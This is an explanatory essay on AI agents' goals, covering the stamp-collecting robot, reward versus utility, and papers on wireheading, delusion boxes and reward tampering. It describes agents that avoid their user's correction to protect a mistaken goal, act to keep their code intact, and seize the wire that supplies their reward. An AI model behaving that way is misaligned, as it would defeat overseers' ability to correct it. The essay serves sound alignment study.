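# Why a goal-directed AI agent wants what it wants: explaining an agent's goals beyond its reward function

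## The stamp-collecting robot and the question of why it wants stamps

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on the results it expects. A person is an agent in this sense, and so is a chess program that looks several moves ahead. People usually explain what an agent does by naming its goal. With artificial agents, the explanation often stops at the reward function, the rule engineers use to score a system's behaviour during training. If the engineers rewarded a system for winning, some people say it wants to win, while others say it really wants reward. Neither answer explains why the engineers chose that rule or how past scores affect the system's present choices.

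In 2015 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, wrote a short story about this kind of confusion. Some philosophers find a robot that collects trinkets. Whenever they offer it a choice, it takes the option that leads to more stamps in its inventory, and it ignores dice, bottle caps and aluminium cans unless it predicts that it can soon trade them for stamps. The philosophers then discover computers and work out that the robot is a program that builds a model of the world from the data of a few sensors. One of them concludes that the robot can't be seeking real stamps, since the real inventory lies outside its head, and must be trying to raise the stamp counter in its memory.

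Soares's verdict is that the robot wants stamps: its program predicts how many stamps each available action would bring and takes the action that brings the most. The counter has no better claim to be the true goal, because the program has no more direct access to a register in memory than to the inventory, and in the story the robot turns down a higher counter for the sake of one stamp. (He then makes the same case about people, whom the philosophers suspect of only ever seeking pleasure.)

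A reader who commented under the story accepted that the robot collects stamps because it wants them, but asked why it wants them. The reader suspected that the philosophers had been trying to ask this all along, and suggested that somebody wanted a great many stamps and built the robot to get them. Perhaps the builder had learned to value stamps by growing up in a household of collectors. Further back, humans evolved a tendency to collect things because it was useful, and some anatomical mutation made tool use possible in primates. By this point, the reader thought, the explanations are no longer teleological (citing a purpose) but only mechanistic.

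That seems right, and it is possible to be fairly exact about where it happens. The builder had stamps in view when designing the robot. The builder's parents may have meant to pass on their hobby, or it may just have rubbed off. Natural selection had nothing in view. Saying that collecting evolved because it was useful sounds like a purpose, but it only means that ancestors who collected left more descendants. Ernst Mayr (1961), an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, drew the line in the same place in *Cause and Effect in Biology*. An individual that runs on a program can act purposefully, he argued, and a historical process can't. He applied this to birds and computers alike: a bird setting off on migration is exactly as purposive as a computer with a program for responding to its inputs. Mayr also noticed that "why" is ambiguous between "how come?" and "what for?". The reader's chain begins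 with links that answer both and ends with links that answer only the first. (Whether this should bother anyone is a separate matter; the reader thought it would mostly bother an agent whose desire had already gone.)

A builder's fondness for stamps doesn't automatically become the robot's goal, and the robot may end up with a different one. The stamp example probably comes from Nick Hay, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose description of a stamp-collecting device is quoted at length in the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Nick J. Hay, M.S*. In it, a keen collector connects a machine to the internet for one year. The machine contains a model of the universe that can predict the data packets it will receive and simulate the effects of those it sends. For every possible sequence of packets, the model works out the final state of the world and counts the stamps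 collected. The machine then sends the sequence with the highest count, and the world ends up "filled with stamps". Hay anticipates the objection that the machine will notice this isn't what the collector had in mind, or will be satisfied with 170,000 stamps. He replies that we have the complete design, and it includes no step where the machine asks itself questions.

The collector's wish explains why the device exists and why it counts stamps rather than bottle caps, but not why it never stops. It never stops because the collector instructed it to pick the largest number, presumably without wanting what that implied.

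### Reward, utility and goals

Hay's collector put the stamp count into the machine by hand. Nobody knows how to do that for most things people want from AI systems, so engineers train the systems instead. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a number called *reward* after its behaviour, and the training process uses that number to change the behaviour. If the robot drops a stamp into the album and the training software records a 1, the 1 is reward. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns such numbers to situations or actions, such as 1 for a stamp in the album, 0 for a bottle cap and −1 for a torn stamp. The rule may sit in software that the robot never comes into contact with, and the engineers can switch it off when they deliver the robot.

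The customer gets the *policy*, the mapping from what the robot observes to what it does. For example, when the camera picks up a stamp on the left, the arm moves left. Training changes the policy. This definition doesn't require a policy to represent stamps, reward, or the future; a long enough table of observations and movements would count.

Soares's robot has a *world model*, an internal representation of its surroundings that it uses to predict the results of its actions. It can predict, for example, that handing over three dice will get it a stamp. It also has something like a *utility function*, which ranks outcomes by giving each a number that a planning agent uses to choose between them. Having 40 stamps might score 40 and having 39 might score 39, so the planner chooses the 40. If the planner weighs each outcome by its probability, the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their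 order. An even chance of 100 stamps or none has an average score of 50, so the planner prefers it to a certain 40.

A reward function and a utility function can be the same formula, "number of stamps", which is probably why people confuse them. The training process applies the reward function to what the robot has just done. The robot uses its utility function before acting, to evaluate the outcomes it predicts. A trained robot may have no utility function, and if training has produced one, it may differ from the engineers' reward function.

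An *intrinsic goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake (philosophers also say "final" or "terminal"), and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it expects this to help it get something else it wants. For Soares's robot, stamps are an intrinsic goal, and a bottle cap is an instrumental goal when somebody will swap a stamp for it. The same thing can be an intrinsic goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. The robot's builder, for example, might want the stamps only in order to sell them.

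In machine learning, "intrinsic motivation" sounds like the first of these, but it means that the reward arises inside the agent instead of coming, as it ordinarily would, from someone's score for a task. Curiosity is the standard case. In a common design, the program computes how badly its world model predicted the latest observation and uses the size of the error as reward, so training pushes it towards things it can't yet predict. A stamp robot trained this way would get more reward for leafing through an unfamiliar album, and less as it got to know the pages. This reward still acts on the policy after the agent has acted, and its internal source doesn't determine what the trained agent pursues for its own sake.

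Research on artificial animals suggests how different an agent's behaviour can be from what it was rewarded for. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023) describes artificial agents driven by curiosity, which rewards them for learning. Nobody designed curiosity-driven learning to produce social behaviour, but it leads the agents to learn about their groupmates and stay together in groups. Grouping alone doesn't reveal whether such an agent wants company for its own sake, wants it as a source of novelty, or wants nothing and merely has a policy that brings it close to others.

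### Four questions in one

In *On aims and methods of ethology* (1963), the zoologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions one can ask about why an animal behaves as it does: what function the behaviour has, how it evolved, what mechanism in the animal causes it, and how it develops during the animal's life. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies these questions to AI systems, following an earlier adaptation by Rahwan and colleagues (2019). In this version, the question about development becomes one about engineering methods, such as training data and architecture, and the question about evolution becomes one about the incentives that shaped the dominant kinds of model.

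The same four questions, slightly adapted, can be asked about a want. The answers below are invented, except those from Soares's story and the reader's reply.

| Question about the want | The robot | Its builder |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do now? | It fills the builder's album | It fills the builder's evenings and brings friends from the stamp club |
| By what mechanism does it work? | A planner ranks actions by the stamps it predicts | Some process in the brain that makes a rare stamp attractive |
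| How did this individual acquire it? | A programmer wrote it in, or training with reward produced it | A childhood among collectors |
| What selected the process that produced it? | The builder tried several training set-ups and kept the one whose robots brought in the most stamps | Evolution, if a tendency to collect once paid off |

Even birds acquire their goals in widely different ways, as two of Mayr's examples show. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow, but it inherits its target and seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, though it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose accepts the first moving thing it can follow as its parent, so it inherits only the capacity to acquire a target. Hay's device resembles the cowbird in this respect, while a robot that learns by reward is closer to the goose.

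Mayr is better known for a coarser division, between proximate and ultimate causes. His example is a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass with northerly winds came through that day. Mayr calls these proximate causes because they acted on this bird at the time. The warbler also eats insects, so it would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and its species has evolved to respond to such signals, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, which stays all year. These are ultimate causes, which worked through natural selection over many thousands of generations.

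*Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) divides Tinbergen's questions in much the same way. Function and evolutionary history explain why a species has its adaptations, while mechanism and development explain how an individual learns and performs the behaviour. Training by reward doesn't fit neatly into either group. It happens within one robot's life, as development does, but it also works a bit like selection, since it strengthens some behaviours and weeds out others.

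Biologists have doubts about both schemes. According to Michael Taborsky (2014), Tinbergen took three of his four problems from Julian Huxley, added development, and found the classification somewhat illogical. In *Cause and effect in biology revisited* (2011), Kevin Laland and colleagues grant that most biologists still accept Mayr's division, but they think it has done harm as well as good. One worry is that causes can run in a circle, because what animals do in their lifetimes changes the conditions under which selection acts on their descendants. A builder who trains the second robot on recordings of the first creates such a circle. The distinctions still work well enough for sorting out what someone is asking.

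Mayr thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by distinguishing what triggers a process from why the process exists. His example is the tadpole. Earlier writers had explained the growth of its legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any time, even when it is far too young to live on land. But thyroid explains what triggers the growth in this tadpole, while life on land explains why frogs have such a growth process at all. Both explanations can be true, and more evidence for one doesn't weaken the other.

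The reader who replied to Soares could accept everything he wrote and still ask why the robot wants stamps, because "its planner ranks actions by predicted stamps" and "its builder liked stamps" answer different questions. But the philosophers in the story dispute how the planner works. They claim that it ranks actions by the predicted state of the counter, which was false for that robot.

Answers to different questions can still be evidence for one another. If the engineers rewarded the robot for collecting stamps, its planner is more likely to rank outcomes by stamps than by dice, though it might also rank them by expected reward. But the rewards explain how the robot acquired its behaviour. The claim that it wants reward is about the mechanism behind that behaviour, and the training history alone can't establish it.

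## How a planning agent picks its actions: stamps or the stamp counter

A single step in the program of Soares's robot determines whether it wants stamps or a high reading on its stamp counter. That step is easier to find after going through the program once from the beginning.

Say the robot has 12 stamps, and somebody lets it take either a stamp or three dice from a table. The program uses new sensor data to add the stamp and the dice to its world model, which already contains, from earlier experience, a trader two tables down who usually swaps dice for stamps. It predicts the outcome of each available action and gives each outcome a number, called its utility. Then it takes the action whose predicted outcome has the highest utility, observes what happens and starts again.

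Predictions are seldom certain, so the program has to average. If P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s after action a, and U(s) is the utility of that outcome, the expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where the sum runs over every outcome the model allows. The rule is to choose the action with the highest EU. Suppose the trader gives two stamps for the dice 80% of the time and otherwise nothing. Taking the stamp leads to 13 stamps for sure. Taking the dice leads to 14 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2, which averages 13.6, so the robot takes the dice. The dice have no utility of their own. Their value comes from the robot's next move, because a planner that looks more than one step ahead values a situation by the best thing it could do from there.

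### The counter test

U here counts the stamps in the predicted inventory. One could replace it with a function that reads the predicted value of the stamp counter, a register in memory, without changing the rest of the program. Normally nobody would notice the difference, because the counter goes up whenever a stamp comes in.

Soares's test distinguishes the two designs by giving the robot a choice. It can have one stamp, or it can have no stamp and the experimenter will raise the counter by ten.

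| Option | Gain if U counts stamps | Gain if U reads the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Take the stamp | 1 | 1 |
| Have the counter raised by ten | 0 | 10 |

The first design takes the stamp and the second takes the ten points. The robot in the story takes the stamp, even when the offer rises to an absurdly large number and then to the highest value the counter can hold.

An observer can infer the robot's utility function from its choice only by knowing what the robot expects. A counter-reading robot would still take the stamp if it saw only a 5% chance that the experimenter could really change the counter, because an offer of ten points would then be worth 0.5 to it, less than the sure point from the stamp. At the same odds, an offer of a million points would be worth 50,000. Refusing the larger offers therefore rules out most degrees of distrust, but it doesn't rule out complete disbelief or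 a robot whose model has no counter in it. The experimenter could address both by first changing the counter a few times where the robot can see it. A stamp-counting robot, meanwhile, would accept the points if it expected a dealer to give stamps to robots with high counters.

### Access and the inner chooser

Soares points out that the program has no "true access" to either the stamps or the counter. To plan for a high counter, it would have to represent the counter, predict how each action would change it and then act, exactly as it does with the stamps in its inventory. The philosophers thought they didn't need a test to tell which one the robot pursues, because only the counter is inside its head. They are imagining a little person in the head who can reach the counter but not the stamps.

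This argument seems right about planning. The program can probably read the register with fewer errors than the inventory, and might change it with less effort. That affects how accurate its predictions are and how much effort its actions take, but not which quantity the utility function takes from the prediction. People know the coins in their pocket better than the balance of a savings account abroad, yet most of them care more about the account. The argument removes a reason for thinking that the robot must want the counter, but it doesn't show that this robot wants stamps. Soares agrees that somebody could build a robot that wants the counter.

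Soares also objects that the philosophers keep explaining the robot's choices by saying that something inside it prefers them. When the robot refuses the ten points, one philosopher concludes that refusing must have a "stampyness" worth more than ten. When it refuses the enormous number, the explanation becomes that stampyness must grow with the offer, and when it refuses the maximum, that there must be a second, faster counter for micro-stampyness. Soares compares this to saying that a wall is red because it consists of tiny red atoms.

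This explanation is suspect because it would have worked just as well if the robot had taken the points. A proper explanation uses parts that don't choose, such as a model, a list of actions, a prediction for each action and a comparison of numbers. The counter-reading design meets this standard because it has the same parts. It also gives a definite prediction about the test, which the behavior of the robot in the story contradicts.

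Soares adds that the counter hypothesis is strictly more complicated and deserves less credence from the start. This is doubtful as a general claim. Predicting the register is an extra step for a robot that already predicts stamps, but "read register 7" is much easier for a programmer to write than a definition of a stamp.

### Agents that can alter what they observe

Soares could stipulate a function that counts stamps in the inventory, but the mathematical theory of ideal agents had mostly based utility on an agent's observations. Its standard example is AIXI, an agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. AIXI receives its reward as part of what it observes, so its utility doesn't depend directly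 on the state of the world.

In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked what agents of this kind would do with a "delusion box". The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and can alter each observation using a program the agent supplies. Until the agent reprograms it, observations pass through unchanged. A stamp robot's delusion box could be as simple as a photograph of a full album fixed in front of its camera.

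Ring and Orseau considered four agents. The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. They argue this by comparing two bounds. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being there, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), so using the box is worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box is there, and an agent that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be.

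The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and sooner is better. It uses the box too, because the box can produce those observations faster than real work can. The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it has the box output something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids the box, because it looks for observations it couldn't have predicted and can learn little from the output of a program it wrote itself. Even this may depend on the box's design, since *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) ties the agent's preference for real observations to the box being unable to generate random ones.

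Of the three agents that use the box, the reinforcement-learning agent replaces only its reward and still observes the rest of the world, whereas the goal-seeker and the predictor have to block their view of it. Observing the world becomes useful once something in it can damage the agent's code. Ring and Orseau work out a special case in which the agent's program can only be replaced by one that always gets zero reward. The optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact, because the box guarantees full reward for as long as the program survives.

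Ring and Orseau offer these as "arguments", not full proofs. For agents of this kind, the philosophers' suspicion is nearly right. If the stamp robot's utility were the number of stamps its camera shows, it would hang up the photograph. But the result covers only agents that compute utility from observations, and a designer doesn't have to build an agent that way just because it has a head.

### Scoring the modelled world

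Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, made this reply in detail. His agent infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed, then computes utility from the state of the model. He introduces the idea with his dogs, which he can't see or hear. He therefore believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from his model of them that they are reasonably happy.

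In the simpler of Hibbard's two small examples, a true-or-false variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 whenever its latest guess matches the variable, and it can overwrite its own observation, which acts as a small delusion box. An agent that keeps watching knows the answer three times out of four and guesses the fourth time, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites the observation, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. The agent could make the sensor show anything, but it predicts, using a model that includes the overwriting, that its guesses would be bad, so it leaves the sensor alone. In the other example, the agent never observes the relevant variable and has to infer it from two others. The pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, which is enough to make it worth watching.

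A stamp robot built like this would predict that hanging up the photograph leaves it with the same inventory and a camera it can't use to find more stamps, so the plan would score no better than doing nothing, and probably worse.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples aren't a general proof. In both, the agent also gains utility from accurate guesses, which gives it an obvious reason to keep observing. He notes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation (though it would have no reason to want the box either). The approach also depends on the quality of the agent's model. A later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), gives the example of mistaking a pistol on the table for a hair dryer. Hibbard thinks an agent with a model that bad will run into simpler and more serious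 trouble than *wireheading*, which means acting directly on its own reward signal or counter instead of on what that signal or counter was meant to measure.

### Changing the goal itself

Hibbard proves that an agent that won't deceive its senses also won't rewrite its utility function into one that is easier to satisfy, as long as it discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, and it rewrites itself only for a strict improvement. The agent evaluates the rewrite with the function it has now. A stamp robot that considers becoming a dust collector predicts a future with plenty of dust and few stamps, so it stays as it is. Hibbard explains in the same way why he doesn't become a meth addict. He predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, and he values them now.

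In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to planners that maximise reward and can access the computer holding their reward function. (They call any agent that optimises a reward signal a reinforcement-learning agent. Whether training by reward produces such an agent is a separate question.) The standard planner scores each future state by whatever reward function will be running at the time, so it gives a high score to plans that install a more generous one. The alternative, which the paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to score all future states by the reward function that is running now.

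The designs are compared in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks by mistake. This mistake is corrected if the agent passes the user. Two floor tiles also flip the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them.

| How the agent plans | What the best agent of this kind does |
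|---|---|
| It maximises the reward it will receive | It sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| It uses its present reward function and foresees that a new one would change its later actions | It avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| It uses its present reward function and plans as if it would always keep it | It neither avoids the user nor alters the tiles, and collects diamonds |
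| It treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | It goes to the user as soon as possible, if it knows the correction is trustworthy, and then collects diamonds |

The rock collector would pass Soares's test, since no offer of points could tempt it away from its rocks. It is also useless to the person who built it, because an agent that protects its goal also protects any mistakes in that goal. The design that ignores future changes avoids this problem, but it can waste effort pushing rocks into the goal area that it later has to clear out.

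Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the rock collector's only reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. The reward function must not itself affect the world, must not carry information about what will happen next, and must score states of the world without regard to which reward function is installed. These assumptions are easy to break. For example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Their method, which traces the causal paths from an agent's actions to its reward, can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists.

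### Learning the goal from the signal

The agent in the last row of the table works out what the user wants instead of having its goal written in, so the programmer wouldn't have to define a stamp. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets up a version of this in which the agent doesn't know the true utility function and the reward it observes may be distorted. In the worst case, the observed reward is the same number whatever the agent has done. Slides by de Font Reaulx contrast the usual set-up, where reward both teaches the agent and is its target, with one where the target is a hidden quantity and rewards are only observations of it.

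It is less clear that an agent could work out what its rewards are observations of. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an ideal agent can never separate the reward signal from what the signal refers to. Suppose the builder's equipment sends the robot a 1 whenever a stamp lands in the album. All the robot's past rewards fit both the hypothesis that stamps in the album satisfy the builder and the hypothesis that the sending of 1s does. To test these, the robot touches two wires together while the album is empty, and a 1 arrives. The signal hypothesis predicted this, but the stamp hypothesis predicted a 0, unless the robot adds the assumption that the wire can give false reports. That assumption saves the stamp hypothesis, but no experiment can count against the signal hypothesis, because the signal is all the robot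 ever receives.

The robot may choose to take over the wire even if it thinks the signal hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose it gives that hypothesis a probability of 1%. It can take a stamp, which is worth 1 under both hypotheses, or take over the wire and send itself 1,000 points, which are worth 1,000 under the signal hypothesis and nothing under the other. The stamp has an expected value of 1 and the wire has an expected value of 10. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that such an agent has an incentive to intervene in how its reward is provided. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

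The ambiguity alone isn't enough to get that far. In the abstract of the journal version, Cohen and colleagues argue from "a few assumptions", and it is fairly easy to see what the argument needs. The agent has to think of the signal hypothesis, not start out almost certain that it is false, and be able to test it without giving up much. Some available action has to give it access to the reward mechanism, which isn't true of a simple system with a handful of permitted moves. The agent also has to prevail over people who want to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* states this last assumption as the claim that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one if winning is possible.

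The most direct objection is that the designer can favour the stamp hypothesis from the start. If the robot gave the rival hypothesis a probability of one in a million instead of 1%, the wire in the example would be worth 0.001 and the robot would take the stamp. This helps, particularly if the available points are limited, but someone has to choose the right probability. Everitt and colleagues' learning agent has the same difficulty. It never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from its data how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants. The designer has to specify this in advance.

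Another objection is that real systems may not aim at reward. Cohen was asked about this in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The 2022 argument concerns an agent that plans and treats its rewards as information about its goal. Whether training produces such agents depends on what reward does during training. Either way, the argument doesn't apply to Soares's robot, because its program never has to infer what to count.

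The 2022 paper also discusses several possible solutions and raises concerns about them. One could make the agent short-sighted, so that it gains nothing from elaborate plans, or have it imitate people instead of maximising anything. It could also pick at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best ("quantilization"), avoid risks, or infer its goal from human behaviour.

### When the world has no stamps in it

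Writing the goal in by hand is difficult if the robot has to learn its world model. The robot starts without one, so when the programmer writes "stamp", the word has nothing in the model to refer to. Hibbard's solution is to give the program a specification, perhaps a description and some pictures, and have it look for a match in the learned model. He accepts that it may find no match, or more than one. If it finds none, he says, the agent may fail or may keep learning to try to find one. He also expects matches to change as the model improves. For example, a robot that can't tell forgeries from real stamps will count both. If it later learns the difference, the specification may fit only the real stamps, only the forgeries, or still both.

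The model can change more drastically than that. An agent's goal may be defined in terms of one model of the world, which the agent then replaces with another. Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in 2011. The robot's first model might divide the table into stamps, dice and bottle caps. After years of learning, it might have a model that predicts better and tracks paper fibres, ink and gum. If the new model has no variable for stamps, the robot's utility function would have nothing to count.

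The program could keep the old model for scoring and use the new one for predicting. Or it could search for the arrangements of fibres and ink that behave most like the stamps in its old model. Either method would probably work for a clean stamp in an album. But the old model may never have been applied to a stamp that is torn in half or has lost its ink. Two translations between the models can give different results in these cases even if they give the same results for every stamp the robot has collected.

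De Font Reaulx gives the example of Kurt, who optimises for holiness. One can fully explain Kurt's psychology even if holiness doesn't exist. In the same way, the category "stamp" in the robot's model explains why it reaches for one piece of paper and ignores another, even if the category fits the world badly. But this explains the robot only while it has that model. Once the model changes, what the robot does depends on how its program carries the goal over to the new one. If the programmer never wrote that part, there isn't yet any fact about whether the robot wants half a stamp.

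## What reward does to an agent that learns

Soares stipulated his robot's utility function, but nobody gives one to a robot that learns from reward. Each time a reward comes in, the training software slightly changes the robot's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After many thousands of changes, the robot reliably fills albums. Whether it now wants stamps, reward or nothing at all depends on what those changes have produced in it.

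### One update

Suppose the robot can open one of two drawers. It stores a number for each drawer, a preference H, and turns the preferences into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

π(a) = e^H(a) / Σ e^H(b)

Here π(a) is the probability of opening drawer a, and the sum runs over both drawers. The preferences start at 0, so each drawer has a probability of 0.50. The robot happens to open the left drawer and finds a stamp, and the software records a reward of 1. The lecture slides in McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) give a rule for the next step:

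new H(a) = H(a) + α × (R − B) × (C(a) − π(a))

R is the reward and α is the step size. C(a) is 1 for the drawer the robot opened and 0 for the other. B is a baseline, normally the average reward so far, but this example uses 0 to keep the arithmetic simple. With a step size of 0.4, the left preference rises by 0.4 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the right one falls by the same amount. Softmax turns 0.2 and −0.2 into probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40.

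A reward of 10 would have raised the left drawer's probability to 0.98, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.40. With the baseline at 0, a reward of 0 would have changed nothing. With the usual baseline, a robot whose rewards now average nearly 1 hardly changes when it gets another 1.

A neural network has far too many parameters to list a preference for every situation, but engineers can train it in the same way:

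θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for all the parameters and s for what the robot observes. The last term is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make the action just taken more likely. This is a *policy gradient*. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh describe the method as gradient ascent on expected reward, meaning that the steps lead uphill on average, though any single step may not. The classic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. As *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains, it runs through a whole episode, adds up the rewards and updates the policy from the total, without ever estimating how good a situation is.

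If the robot turned its head before opening the drawer, the update makes head-turning more likely too. Over many episodes this effect mostly averages out, because the robot turns its head before opening empty drawers as often as before opening full ones. But it doesn't average out for a habit that always accompanies the rewarded behaviour.

R enters the formula only as a multiplier, so the policy needn't observe the reward, predict it or represent it internally. The robot's observation s might be a camera picture of two drawers, while the reward is on a computer in another building. Rewards for actions the robot never tries also have no effect on it. If a loose panel hides the wire that carries the reward, a robot that never opens the panel learns nothing about the thousand points it could send itself. The ideal planners that alter their own signal could have worked out that those points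 were available before opening the panel.

### Methods that predict reward

Other methods give the agent a prediction of reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates methods that learn a model of the environment from those that don't. It divides the second group into methods that adjust a policy directly and methods that learn values and derive a policy from them.

The value of an action in a situation is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves in a given way afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a short corridor with a reward of 1 at the end. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the last move towards the end is worth 1, the move before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. The earlier squares never yield reward themselves, but they acquire a *learned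 value* because they lead to it. If delay did not reduce the reward, every move would be worth 1, even one in the wrong direction, since the agent could always turn round. The values would then give it no reason to hurry.

An agent that picks the action with the highest value relies on an estimate of future reward. But it learned this estimate in familiar situations and may not represent why the reward comes. If the engineers moved the album to the other end of the corridor, the robot would walk to the old spot until further training changed its estimates.

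A planner with a learned model could change its plan as soon as it found out about the move. In the version Murphy describes, the agent learns from experience both where each action leads and how much reward it brings.

| Method | What training changes | What the agent uses to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | The policy itself | The policy, which need not predict reward |
| Value learning | Estimates of future reward | The action with the highest estimate |
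| Planning with a learned model | Predictions of what each action leads to and what reward follows | The plan with the highest predicted reward |

The planner can fairly be said to aim at predicted reward, although its model may tie that reward to the stamps or, as in Cohen and colleagues' argument, to the wire. Many practical systems combine the methods. In an "actor-critic" system, the critic estimates values, and training uses these estimates to adjust the policy, which is called the actor.

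### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, thought his field had mistaken reward, a multiplier in the learning update, for a goal. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he predicted that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) won't primarily value their reward signal for its own sake. He also made the conceptual claim that reward changes the agent, or "chisels cognitive grooves" into it, rather than acting as a kind of utility function.

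Turner illustrates this with pizza. Someone goes out with friends after work and takes a bite, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. A process of credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite. These might include "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", "the pizza shop is nearby" and a routine for getting out a wallet. None of these is about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to see friends and buy pizza. Turner accepts that if the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would have strengthened that thought, and enough repetition could produce someone who cares about reward for its own sake. But he denies that reward creates such thoughts in the first place.

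(In a footnote he concedes that most people, unless they were really hungry, would probably take the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. His main example is therefore less clean than it looks.)

To make the dispute testable, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Such an agent doesn't have to represent reward explicitly. Turner's test has the same structure as Soares's counter test, with a reward signal in place of the counter.

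Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that love reward, contrary to a popular reply. One of his arguments is that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures devoted to it. Another is more concrete and seems stronger. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. An agent that loves reward has no advantage over one that wants to reach the goal or one that wants to reach red things, because all three score the same.

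Turner adds that an agent that already wants to put rubbish in bins, and understands its own training, would leave the reward button alone for the same reason that Hibbard's agent declines to rewrite its utility function. This argument holds only if the agent acquires that goal before it learns to seek the button. Turner recognizes that an agent that presses the button by accident early in training would learn to press it again, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

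Some theorems also guarantee that certain learning methods will find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that if these theorems applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually force everyone to travel there and take it. The guarantees require much more exploration than a real agent could survive, since trying every action would soon destroy it.

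### Objections from planning and from better scores

The title of Turner's essay is broader than its argument. Turner acknowledges that AIXI maximises reward, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. The argument therefore doesn't cover a system that drafts fifty answers, scores each with a learned reward function and returns the best one, since that system chooses by score regardless of what the network that drafted the answers was doing.

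The note isn't quite conclusive for policy gradients either, because they can train a policy that itself learns from reward. In the two-drawer example, suppose the engineers move the stamps to a different drawer from one episode to the next, and the robot can observe and remember its recent rewards. The best policy is now roughly "stay after a 1, switch after a few 0s", and policy-gradient training can find it. Even if the engineers then freeze the parameters for good, the robot will still follow the reward from drawer to drawer. It would probably follow a false signal too, since nothing in its training favoured looking for the stamps themselves. Many policies, however, don't observe their reward as this robot does.

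Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), made a broader objection in a comment under the essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually move it toward pursuing reward.

This is only true if doing the task and getting the most reward sometimes require different actions during training. If they never do, both policies earn the same reward and Turner's red object example applies. Christiano thought perfect agreement between the two was an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that when people score a system's answers, the system can almost always do slightly better by working out what the scorer will like. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that other features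 of the training process could favour a policy with slightly lower reward. He also said that an agent that already liked completing tasks might avoid the experiences that would change its mind.

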